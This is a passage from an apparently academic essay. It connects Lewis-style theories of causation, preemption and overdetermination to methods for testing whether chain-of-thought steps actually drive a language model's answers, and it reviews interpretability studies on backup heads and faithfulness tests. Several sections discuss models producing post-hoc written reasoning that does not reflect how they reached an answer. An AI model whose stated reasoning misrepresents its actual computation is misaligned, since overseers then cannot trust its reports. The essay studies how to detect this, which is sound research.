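In *Degrees of influence and the problem of pre-emption*, Maslen (2004) tried to work out what a degree of influence could be. Maslen revised Lewis's approach to preemption to meet objections and compared it with a rival account by Igal Kvart, but concluded that none of these accounts solves the problem.

*Causation, Influence, and Effluence* (Schaffer 2001) describes a case that is hard to reconcile with measuring the degree of causation by the amount of influence. Pam has a single button and Bob, in another room, has a vast switchboard, both connected to electrodes on a man called Vic. Pam presses her button and electrocutes Vic while Bob just watches. Her button would not have worked a millisecond earlier, and if she had pressed it a millisecond later, Bob would have stepped in and given Vic the same shock at the same time. No change to what Pam did would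 have made any difference to the electrocution, whereas Bob could have varied its strength and timing in many ways. Schaffer thinks it obvious that Pam caused the electrocution and that Bob was only a bystander, but Bob seems to have far more influence over it.

The best reply again uses a chain. Jovanović's *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* develops an argument by Paul Noordhof that this is another version of Frankfurt's story about the neuroscientist. Bob has to monitor something, such as a signal in part of the wire between Pam's button and Vic. Pam's press influences whether that part of the wire carries a signal. Once Bob has finished checking, it is too late for him to act, so a different signal would mean a different shock, and Pam is therefore a cause. Noordhof also objects that using a switchboard is too different from just watching to count as an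 alteration of it.

The chain makes Pam a cause, but not more of a cause than Bob. Her press can produce only two results at the first link, a signal or no signal, and under Goh's rule she would get no credit for anything beyond that. To rank her above Bob, Lewis still has to exclude the switchboard as too distant.

Jovanović argues that the reply fails completely for a similar case from Ned Hall. Suzy throws an ordinary rock at a bottle. Billy throws a Smart Rock with sensors, a computer and its own engine. It follows Suzy's rock all the way and would take over if hers went even slightly off course, so that the bottle would break in exactly the same way at exactly the same time. Suzy's rock hits the bottle and the Smart Rock does nothing. Because it is never too late for the Smart Rock to intervene, there is no intermediate stage from which a chain could run to the shattering. Lewis's theory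 therefore doesn't count Suzy's throw as the cause, even though it is.

One might object that even a Smart Rock needs a little time to react. Jovanović answers that physics imposes this limit, and that an analysis of the concept of causation should also work under other physical laws. This answer seems fair as a criticism of Lewis, but it matters less for language models. A network computes each piece of text in a fixed number of layers, so there is always a last stage after which nothing in the network can correct the result. A chain could in principle run through that stage, although the experimenter would have to change the network's internal values to find it.

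In both cases, a backup takes influence away from the real cause. *Casting a Shadow on Lewis's Theory of Causation* (Sayan, 2019) describes a backup that has influence of its own. Two boards stand in sunlight, one behind the other. The taller one is nearer the sun, and the same ray just grazes the top of both. The front board blocks all the light that would otherwise reach the back one. Sayan argues that the front board therefore causes the whole shadow, including the part beyond the back board. The back board is only a backup that would cast that part if the front one were missing.

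If either board were a little taller, the shadow would be longer. If either were a little shorter, the shadow's far edge wouldn't move, because the other board would still block the light. The boards influence the shadow in the same way, yet on Sayan's view only one is a cause. Lewis can't exclude the back board's influence as too distant, as he did with Billy's, because even the smallest increase in its height would lengthen the shadow.

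Some philosophers may object that a shadow is only an absence of light and that absences don't have causes. Sayan points out that the same puzzle arises for the cooling of the ground, which is an ordinary physical change. A better objection is that a taller back board would catch some light and so no longer be idle. Its influence would then show what it could do in a different situation, not what it did in the actual one. Researchers run this risk whenever they study a cause by altering it. For example, if they change the total in a line that the model had ignored, the model may notice the discrepancy and start using the line.

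### Raising the chance of an effect

Lewis's earlier, chance-based account, in his 1986 postscripts to *Causation*, requires only that the effect's chance be much higher with the cause than without it, so it doesn't need a range of alterations.

"Much higher" could refer to the difference between the two chances or to their ratio. Suppose one event raises the chance of an effect from 1% to 10% and another raises it from 90% to 99%. Both add nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the chance by ten and the second by only 1.1. The probability drop measures the difference, and the log-probability drop measures the ratio. Log-odds also treat the two cases alike, rising by about 2.4 in each, because both events multiply the odds of the effect by 11 (from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 9, and from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1). Choosing a graded score therefore involves choosing what counts as "much higher".

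A cause can even lower the chance of its effect. Suppose Suzy hits a bottle on 50% of her throws and Billy on 90% of his, but Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws and hits. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, although it lowered the chance of shattering from 90% to 50%. Lewis can handle this case with a chain of dependence. Suzy's throw raised the chance that her rock would be in the air, and once it was in the air and Billy had not thrown, the bottle's chance of shattering depended on her rock.

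A score that compares only the beginning and the end doesn't use such a chain, so it would give Suzy's throw minus 40 points. The same could happen when researchers delete a line and let the model continue from there. If the model replaces a clumsy calculation with a more reliable one, the original answer becomes more likely, and the deleted line gets a negative score even though the model had used it.

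### Measuring influence in bits

The philosopher James Woodward took a different view of influence. As Goh reports, Woodward doubts that it explains what causation is, but thinks it may help to distinguish causal relationships that are more specific from those that are less so. Griffiths and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in 2015. They use mutual information, which is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. In their measure, the experimenter sets the value of the cause *C* and records the effect *E*:

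$$I(\hat{C};E)=\sum_{c}P(\hat{c})\sum_{e}P(e\mid\hat{c})\,\log_2\frac{P(e\mid\hat{c})}{P(e)}$$

The hat means that the experimenter chose the value rather than just observing it. *P*(*e*) is the overall probability of an outcome across all the chosen values.

The soldiers obey the major over the sergeant. If the major is equally likely to shout "Advance!", "Retreat!", "Take cover!" or "Halt!" and the sergeant always shouts "Advance!", each response has an overall probability of 1/4, but a probability of 1 once the major has given the matching order. The ratio of these probabilities is 4 for every order, and log₂ 4 is 2, so the major's order carries 2 bits of information about what the soldiers do. If the sergeant's order varies and the major always shouts "Advance!", the soldiers always advance. The ratio is then 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the sergeant's order carries 0 bits.

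Chance-raising gives a different result. If the major says nothing, the soldiers still advance on the sergeant's order, so the chance of an advance doesn't fall. The major's order scores zero on the test that removes it and 2 bits on the test that varies it.

The number of bits depends on how likely each order is. If the major shouts "Advance!" 97% of the time and each of the other orders 1% of the time, his order carries only about 0.24 bits, although the soldiers obey him just as strictly. The number of bits also depends on what stays fixed. If the major is silent, the sergeant's order carries the full 2 bits.

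A variable that carries more information about an effect is not always more of a cause of it. In a building with 16 floors, a passenger's choice of button carries 4 bits about where the lift goes if every floor is equally likely. The main power switch carries at most 1 bit because it has only two positions. It would be odd to conclude that the switch is a quarter as much a cause of the lift's arrival at the ninth floor as the button is. The button is more specific, which is what Woodward wanted to capture.

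Chains make the difference clearer. In Frankfurt's story, suppose Jones's initial brain state is equally likely to lead him to comply or to stray. That state carries 1 bit about the next stage, in which the neuroscientist stays out or steps in. If an experimenter could set that stage directly to each of the three alterations Lewis considers, with equal probability, the stage would carry about 0.92 bits about Jones's behaviour. Under Goh's rule, a chain is as strong as its weaker link, so Jones's brain state would get 0.92. But the brain state carries 0 bits about his behaviour, because he does what the neuroscientist wants either way. The information measure detects influence between the two ends of a chain, and Lewis introduced chains to handle cases without such influence.

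### What a drop in probability resembles

A researcher who deletes one line and measures the new probability of the original answer is taking much the same approach as Lewis did in 1986. A test of influence would instead alter the line in several ways.

The two tests can disagree about the chair problem. Suppose the model copies its answer from the addition but uses the multiplication if the addition is missing. Deleting the addition leaves 42 as the answer and may barely change its probability. If the addition's total is instead set to 42, 48, 36 or 40 with equal probability, and the model always repeats that total, the line carries 2 bits of information about the answer. If the model repeats an altered total 70% of the time and otherwise answers 42, the line still carries about 1.17 bits.

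The probability drop arguably does measure influence if the effect is taken to be the model's whole probability distribution over the candidate answers. This distribution can vary in many small ways, so it is the kind of finely described event Lewis had in mind. His definition requires only two different outcomes, and the size of the shift measures how far apart they are, which is one of his dimensions of influence.

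The amount of influence can legitimately be read as a degree of causation, but measuring it takes more than one probability and more than one edit. Suppose a model gives the answer 42 a probability of 93.6%, 48 a probability of 4.7% and 36 a probability of 1.7%. An edit that swapped the probabilities of 48 and 36 would change the distribution but not the probability of 42, so a test that measured only the drop in that probability would miss the change. Comparing the full distributions would detect it, and trying a range of edits would show whether the distribution follows the content of the edited line.

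## What a probability score shows when two steps each suffice

A researcher might hope to detect redundant causes by measuring probabilities, because deleting a step should change the answer's probability a little even when another step suffices. Mueller (2024) considers this objection to his own argument in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. He writes about components inside a network rather than written steps, but the reasoning applies to both.

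The objection is that the standard puzzles treat causation as all-or-nothing, whereas networks work with continuous quantities. Influence in Lewis's account also comes in degrees, so the account can handle partial causes. Mueller agrees that partial causes become easier to handle, but replies that "the issue has simply shifted". If several parts each produce nearly the same result, removing one changes little even on a continuous scale.

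He gives the example of two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation to about the level that produces some behaviour. When both are active, the third neuron's activation rises only slightly further, because its response levels off. A researcher who removes the two neurons one at a time sees a small effect each time and may conclude that neither contributes.

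Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from two kinds of preemption that others had already found, both forms of self-repair: backup heads, which make up for a disabled attention head, and the Hydra effect, in which the rest of a network compensates for a removed part. Mueller thinks deleting the main part will reveal it, while the backup stays hidden until the main part is gone. But deletion reveals the main part only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect backup would compensate fully for the loss.

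The best-known backups are imperfect. They are attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and they help it complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three other heads normally contribute most to the answer "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads made up most of the loss.

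Mueller also concedes that when several causes in a network have the same effect, their contributions often add up. Each cause then makes a measurable difference, so testing parts one at a time can find it. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy was common, but it wasn't clear that any group of parts had the same effect whether some or all of them were active. If no such groups exist, a sensitive enough graded score would solve the problem.

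### Whether overdetermination occurs in language models

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in neural networks, but uses "redundancy" as another word for it. This does not contradict Mueller, who had already accepted that redundancy is common and was looking for something narrower, in which an extra cause adds nothing.

The best candidate comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, in which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They sorted the connections between the network's parts into three types. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They removed one or two inputs and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Removing one input from an OR gate had little effect. Almost all the inputs to an OR gate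 also came from heads with the same function, as expected if they were interchangeable.

This is decent evidence that Mueller's remark no longer holds, at least for a small model. However, "little effect" may still mean some effect, and connections can be sorted into the wrong type of gate. Chen and colleagues ran one test that breaks connections in a working run and another that repairs them in a broken run. They assigned a connection to an OR gate if it mattered only in the repair. They warn that if the repair test keeps too many connections, additive ones end up among the OR gates. They also found that ADDER gates contribute the most to the output, which supports Mueller's view that effects usually add.

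*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a clear case of effects adding up in models that take both images and text. It tested pictures that conflict with a model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge, and disabling all of them often flips the answer. In 85.5% of the examples where it flipped, no single head was enough to flip it when disabled alone. But disabling one head still lowered the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a graded score could find heads that a flip test would miss.

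Other results are harder to classify. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five main induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. This removed only 3.6% of that ability in GPT-2-large and 4.7% in GPT-2-medium, but up to 63.7% in other models. The remaining heads compensate in the two GPT-2 models, but these figures don't show whether their contributions add. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few connections in common can each preserve a model's accuracy. The proof assumes that the model contains two sets of connections that make matching contributions, so it doesn't show how often such redundancy occurs.

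Even the examples of preemption are in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are never idle. They call them counterweights, because these parts always push against the main part's signal, and removing the signal releases the push. A single deletion can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they turned the signal down in stages. On their scale, λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. They predicted that the contribution of a part *r* would follow a straight line:

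$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means the part is a counterweight. A backup that switches on would instead stay flat and then jump. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 tested parts had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at half strength fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

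If Ahmad and colleagues are right, deleting a main part both removes support for the answer and reduces opposition to it. A small net change would then be the sum of two larger, opposite changes. But three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the rule, so some of them may still be ordinary backups.

The effects of redundant causes inside networks often seem to add up, but an extra cause may also add almost nothing. None of these studies tested written steps, which could combine in either way.

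### Three ways for two steps to combine

Mueller recommends building toy models with redundancy designed into them to find out which methods detect it. The sum about the chairs can serve as one. Suppose that the model chooses between 42, 43 and "other", which stands for all remaining answers together. With no written reasoning, their logits are 0, 0 and 2. Each step adds 6 to the logit of the number it states. The multiplication comes first and the addition later, and both state 42. They could combine under any of three rules:

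- Additive: the contributions add up, so 42 gains 12.
- Capped: an answer can gain at most 6, however many steps support it.
- Overriding: only the later step counts if it is present, and the earlier one counts if the later one is missing.

A network can easily produce the cap. Chen and colleagues built an OR gate from the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where *x* is the number of active inputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function equals 0 with no active inputs and 1 with one or two. Multiplying it by 6 gives the capped rule. Attention could have a similar effect. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, with weights that add up to 1, so splitting its attention between two copies of 42 may produce much the same output as reading one copy.

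Under the additive rule, the probability of 42 with both steps in place is

$$P(42)=\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+e^{0}+e^{2}}\approx 0.99995$$

The other two rules have *e*⁶ in place of *e*¹², which gives 0.9796. The same formula gives the probability of 42 after each edit:

| Edit | Additive | Capped | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99995 | 0.9796 | 0.9796 |
| Delete either step | 0.9796 | 0.9796 | 0.9796 |
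| Delete both steps | 0.1065 | 0.1065 | 0.1065 |
| Change the earlier step to 43 | 0.4955 | 0.4955 | 0.9796 |
| Change the later step to 43 | 0.4955 | 0.4955 | 0.0024 |

Deleting one step never flips the answer. Deleting both does, because "other" then leads with a probability of 0.787.

### Saturation and the choice of scale

The three graded scores give very different impressions of the same deletions:

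| Deletion and scale | Additive | Capped or overriding |
|---|---|---|
| One step, drop in probability | 0.020 | 0 |
| One step, drop in log-probability | 0.021 | 0 |
| One step, drop in log-odds | 6 | 0 |
| Both steps, drop in probability | 0.893 | 0.873 |
| Both steps, drop in log-probability | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| Both steps, drop in log-odds | 12 | 6 |

If the steps' effects add in log-odds, scoring each step by the change in log-odds solves the problem. Each step gets a score of 6, which is exactly what it contributed, and the two scores sum to the effect of deleting both. Deleting one step lowers the answer's probability by only 0.020 because the answer is saturated, meaning its probability stays close to 1. Even so, the chance of a different answer rises from about 1 in 19,400 to 1 in 49.

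This difference may be impossible to measure from the model's answers alone. A researcher who can't see the probabilities has to run the model many times and count how often it answers 42. With both steps present, the model would probably answer 42 in all of a thousand runs, whether its log-odds were 9.9 or 12. Measuring log-odds reliably near certainty requires access to the model's logits.

Additional steps make the saturation worse. If a third step also added 6 to the logit of 42, deleting one of the three would lower the probability by only 0.00005, although the log-odds would still fall by 6. This may help explain another finding in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. For three of its four models, a smaller share of steps was indispensable in solutions to difficult competition problems than in solutions to school arithmetic problems. The paper suggests that harder problems lead to longer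 solutions, in which each step matters less.

If the contributions are capped, no choice of scale helps, because deleting one step leaves every logit unchanged. Any score calculated from the logits is therefore zero, the same as for a step that the model ignores. Mueller meant this case when he said that the problem had shifted. The toy model's cap is exact, but with a real one, deleting a step would probably change the logits slightly, as it does with GPT-2's backups. A graded score would then be nonzero, but its size would depend on how imperfect the cap was and not on how much the step can do.

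The calculation also matters for the OR gates in GPT-2 small, because Chen and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that also saturates. Under the additive rule, the divergence is 0.02 after deleting one step and 2.24 after deleting both, so a purely additive pair would look like an OR gate. This is less of a worry in their experiment because GPT-2 small is not very certain on the task. A lead of 2.57 logits gives the right name about 93% of the two names' combined probability.

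Real text may not follow any of the three rules. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) repeated a word in the input of ModernBERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured the probability the model then gave that word. In one type of sentence, the probability peaked at 0.668 after three copies and fell to 0.372 after thirty. If reasoning steps behaved like this, deleting one of many could make the answer more likely, and that step would get a negative score.

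### Changing a step instead of deleting it

The capped and overriding rules give the same result as each other for every possible deletion, but changing the content of a step can distinguish them. Changing the earlier step to read 43 lowers the probability of 42 to 0.4955 under the capped rule but leaves it at 0.9796 under the overriding rule. Lewis likewise considered many alterations of a cause, not just its absence.

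Changing a step also reveals capped redundancy, which deleting the step misses on every scale. In the capped case, the change leaves 42 and 43 tied, so even a flip test might detect it.

Here the log-odds are less informative than the probabilities. Changing a step under the additive rule lowers the log-odds of 42 by 9.89, and so does changing the later step under the overriding rule. But 42 keeps half the probability under the additive rule and almost none under the overriding rule, because it started higher under the additive rule. Researchers should report the probabilities before and after an edit as well as the drop in log-odds.

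Changing one of two steps that agree also makes them contradict each other. Suppose a model draws equally on both steps when they agree but relies on the later one when they don't. The edits would give exactly the results in the overriding column, and a researcher would conclude that the multiplication had contributed nothing, when it had contributed as much as the addition. The test measured how the model responds to a conflict that wasn't in the original reasoning.

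*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for parts of an idealised network. Replacing a part's value with its value from another run can flip a decision that no single deletion would flip. The effects of replacement and deletion depend on two different quantities, and in general neither quantity limits the other. A part can therefore seem dispensable when tested only by deletion.

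Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions can support claims about the effect of a particular edit on a measure, such as the average change in probability over a set of prompts. They think it is largely impossible to verify, without controlled supervision, what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. A score from changing the multiplication to 43 is evidence about that edit. Treating the score as the multiplication's share of the original answer requires a further assumption about how the model combines steps that agree.

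### Joint edits

A joint edit changes two or more steps at once, so it can reveal a step that another step was backing up. In the toy model, deleting both steps lowers the probability of 42 by at least 0.87 under every rule. A simple way to measure redundancy is to subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect:

$$I_{12}=D_{12}-D_1-D_2$$

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the drops from deleting each step alone, and *D*₁₂ is the drop from deleting both. Gong and colleagues use the same quantity and extend it to larger groups. The quantity is zero if the effects add. In log-odds, it is 0 under the additive rule and 6 under the other two. In probability, it is 0.853 under the additive rule and 0.873 under the others. The choice of scale therefore matters just as much with joint edits, because saturation can make additive steps look like perfect backups for each other.

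Gong and colleagues found a strong interaction of this kind in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that a perfectly idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in the intact model. The two can have the same activity and the same effect when removed alone, and small changes to either can affect the output equally little. Any score that uses only this information must give them the same value.

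To find the backups, they measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the main heads were gone. By this measure, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, they already knew which main heads to remove. When they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing.

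Mueller expects this to make overdetermination harder to find than preemption. If deleting a main part has some effect, a researcher can start there and look for its backups. But if two steps back each other up perfectly, deleting either one alone has no effect, so the researcher has no obvious place to start.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) also used joint edits on text, adding pairs of words to sentences and measuring how a model's sentiment rating changed. In "horribly bad", the two words do much the same thing, so their effect is mostly redundant. In "really bad", nearly all the effect comes from "bad". In "not bad", the words together mean something that neither means alone. Each example needs only four versions of the sentence: one with neither word, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

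A joint edit must still include every source of the answer, and for a real model the question is one of them. If the question also supplied 6 logits under the capped rule, deleting both written steps would have no effect, and the steps would look decorative. The researcher can't delete the question too, because the model would no longer have a problem to solve.

### Dividing the credit

Once a joint edit shows that two steps matter together, there is still the matter of how much credit each should get. One answer comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a way to divide the gains of cooperation. Add the steps one at a time, record how much each raises the probability of the answer, and average the results over every possible order. With two steps, the Shapley value of the multiplication is

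$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(v_1-v_0)+(v_{12}-v_2)\big]$$

where *v*₀ is the probability of 42 with no steps, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the probabilities with one step, and *v*₁₂ is the probability with both. Under the capped rule, the multiplication raises the probability by 0.873 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its value is about 0.437. The addition gets the same. Together they account for the whole effect. The True-Thinking Score, a measure designed for steps of written reasoning, likewise combines an effect with the other reasoning intact and an effect with it disturbed.

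Under the additive rule, each step has a value of 0.447, which is very close to the capped result, again because of saturation. In log-odds, each step gets 6 under the additive rule and 3 under the capped rule.

The Shapley value is less satisfactory under the overriding rule. Deleting steps gives the same results as under the capped rule, so each step again gets 0.437. But the model used only the later step. The earlier step gets a share because the Shapley value averages in the effect that step would have had if the later one had been missing.

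Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer another measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five supporters would have to switch sides before another supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each supporter's responsibility is 1 because every vote for the winner is already decisive.

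If the outcome is that the model answers 42, deleting either step makes the other decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. This holds whether the steps are additive or capped, because responsibility depends only on whether the answer changes, not on how much its probability falls. Unlike the flip test, it therefore counts both steps as causes, and it does so without needing a graded effect.

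The measure can also give an idle backup a score of 0, but only if the description of what happened is detailed enough. If the description includes only who threw a rock and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy gets 0. Suzy then gets 1 if we may suppose that Billy throws and misses even when her rock is not in the way, and 1/2 otherwise. To describe a chain of thought in this much detail, a researcher would need to know which step the model had read, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

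Chockler and Halpern handle this uncertainty with a degree of blame, which is the average responsibility over all the situations that someone considers possible. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a researcher thinks the multiplication is equally likely to have been a joint cause with a responsibility of 1/2 or an idle backup with 0, its degree of blame is 1/4. That average accurately summarizes what the researcher knows, but the multiplication's responsibility is not 1/4 in either case.

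There is some evidence that people divide responsibility this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people judged members of a group better than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed. This supports the measure as an account of how people assign responsibility, but it does not show that a network's steps contribute in the same proportions.

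### The cost of testing combinations

To calculate an exact Shapley value, researchers have to test every combination of steps. A chain of *n* steps has 2ⁿ combinations, so ten steps require 1,024 tests and thirty require more than a billion. Including one altered version of each step raises the count for ten steps to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Researchers can sample combinations at random instead, but they may miss a rare combination that matters. Exact degrees of responsibility are also hard to compute, and Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general method.

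Shorter reasoning would help because less of it is redundant. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) searched for the smallest part of a chain of thought that still supported the answer. With an ordinary prompt, the chains averaged 9.8 steps and about 46% was redundant. With a prompt for concise reasoning, they averaged 6.4 steps and 32% was redundant. Dividing the text into smaller units exposed more redundant material, so there is no single correct list of steps to test, and testing a finer list takes much more computation.

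Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It deletes steps one at a time, permanently leaving out any whose removal changes nothing. In the capped example, it discards whichever it tests first, the multiplication or the addition, and the other then tests as essential. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in networks, where greedy search recovers only one input of an OR gate and the search order determines which one.

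A better method that still takes little compute is to test each step twice, once by deleting it while the others are present and once by restoring it while the others are absent. The number of tests then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Mueller recommends combining these two kinds of intervention, as do Chen and colleagues, and Heimersheim and Nanda had suggested it earlier. In the toy model, restoring either step raises the probability of 42 from 0.1065 to 0.9796 under all three rules, so the method misses neither. But an idle backup also passes the restoration test, because restoring a step shows only that it can produce the answer without the others.

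Some steps would fail both tests even though they matter. Suppose the question asks for the total cost of the chairs. The model can get the number of chairs from either the multiplication or the addition, and a third step multiplies that number by the price. Deleting the multiplication changes nothing because the addition is still there, and restoring only the multiplication changes nothing because the third step is missing. Chen and colleagues' analysis avoids such cases by assuming that each gate feeds directly into the output. That assumption is harder to defend for a chain of thought, where steps usually feed into other steps.

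### Thresholds

Researchers often turn graded scores into yes-or-no results. Mueller points out that those who map circuits usually choose an arbitrary minimum effect, count the parts that exceed it as causes and discard the rest. This brings back the problems of the flip test.

In the toy model, a threshold of 0.05 in probability excludes both additive steps, while a threshold of 1 in log-odds includes both. Capped steps fall below the threshold on either scale. Mueller also warns that a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so tests that change one thing at a time would systematically miss those kinds. In written reasoning, these tests are most likely to miss calculations that the model later checks or repeats, which may be the ones it treats as most important.

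Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, explains why it is hard to choose a threshold on principle. Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. Some people would say that only Julie killed him, since her dose was enough. But that would seem odd if Jane had given him 99% of a lethal dose, and there is no percentage at which she becomes a cause. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count every contribution as a cause. That works better for poison than for probabilities, because even a change of punctuation can shift a probability.

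A threshold can mislead even when researchers edit many parts together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled groups of attention heads until the model's performance reached a target, then reduced each group while it still met that target. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads, leaving just that head out of its group made the group miss the target. Nearly all the heads therefore look essential, but most groups only just met the target, so a tiny change could make them miss it. The number of correct answers better shows how much single heads contributed. With a group disabled, the models typically answered 4 of 15 questions correctly. Restoring the whole group raised this to 8, but restoring the most helpful single head raised it only to 5.5.

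## Experiments that edit one step and read the answer's probability

Researchers know how the steps combine in a toy model, but in an experiment on a real model they have only the score. A score near zero may mean that the model did not use the step, had another route to the answer, corrected for the edit, or was too certain of its answer for the probability to change much. Which of these explanations an experiment can rule out depends mostly on which text the researchers leave in place.

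### Truncated reasoning and inserted mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that many later studies have copied. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut each chain off at every possible point, including before the first sentence, and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.

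The researchers had the probability of every answer choice, but they scored only whether the answer stayed the same. They plotted how often it stayed the same against the position of the edit and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
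| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Lanham and colleagues interpret a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, written after the model's conclusion is already inevitable. But when several steps are each sufficient for the answer, truncation detects only the influence of the first. In the chairs example, cutting the chain off after the multiplication leaves the answer at 42, so the addition would count as post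 hoc even if the model had copied its answer from it.

Removing the whole chain edits every written step at once but leaves the question in place as a possible backup, which limits what we can conclude from the paper's finding about model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did when the chain was removed. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can often answer confidently from the question alone. If so, the written reasoning may still contribute to the larger model's answer when it is there, even though the model can reach that answer without it.

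Inserted mistakes changed more answers than truncation on all eight tasks. We would expect this if steps back each other up, because a mistake conflicts with the backup step, while deleting a step doesn't. However, in the mistake test the model also writes new text, which can change the answer by chance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Replacing a step with an irrelevant fact

*LIFT* replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from the same subject area, chosen from about 350,000 facts and equations. The model first rewrites the fact in the style of the original step. *LIFT* measures the effect on a log-probability scale, so a score of 3 means the original answer has become *e*³, or about 20, times less likely. One version of the test rewrites the later steps, another keeps them fixed, and a third deletes the step and everything after it.

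On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the three versions gave average scores of 0.58 with rewritten steps, 0.43 with fixed steps and 3.47 with truncation for Qwen3-8B without *LIFT*'s training. Steps that matter little individually therefore seem to matter a great deal together, as redundant steps would.

But truncation usually removes several steps. If a chain has *n* steps that contribute equally and additively, truncation removes (*n* + 1)/2 of them on average. The truncation score is about eight times the score with fixed steps, and additive steps would produce that ratio only if the chain had 15 of them. Most school problems need fewer, so simple addition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Saturation might, because it can make even additive steps look redundant on a log-probability scale.

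*LIFT* also gives an example in which every score is zero. The question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of rave music, at a funeral. It includes the facts that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing, and that raves are energetic. Qwen3-4B wrote four steps and correctly answered that it would be unusual. Replacing any one step left the answer's log-probability unchanged to eleven digits.

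The paper concludes that the answer was predetermined and the reasoning was a post-hoc explanation. That may be right, but the facts in the reasoning are all in the question, so the model could have recovered them from there. A change of exactly zero is also strange, since almost any edit shifts a network's logits slightly. The model was probably so certain before and after the edit that the computer rounded the log-probability to zero. The log-odds, calculated directly from the logits, might still have changed.

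### Corrupting a step and deleting the rest

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and asked for the answer at that point. For example, they changed 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. They tested three models on matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and school arithmetic, using 100 examples per task.

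Their score is based on a margin *m*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival. They divide the margin by *S*, a measure of how much the model's logits vary, and calculate

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}/S-m_{\text{edited}}/S}{|m_{\text{clean}}/S|}$$

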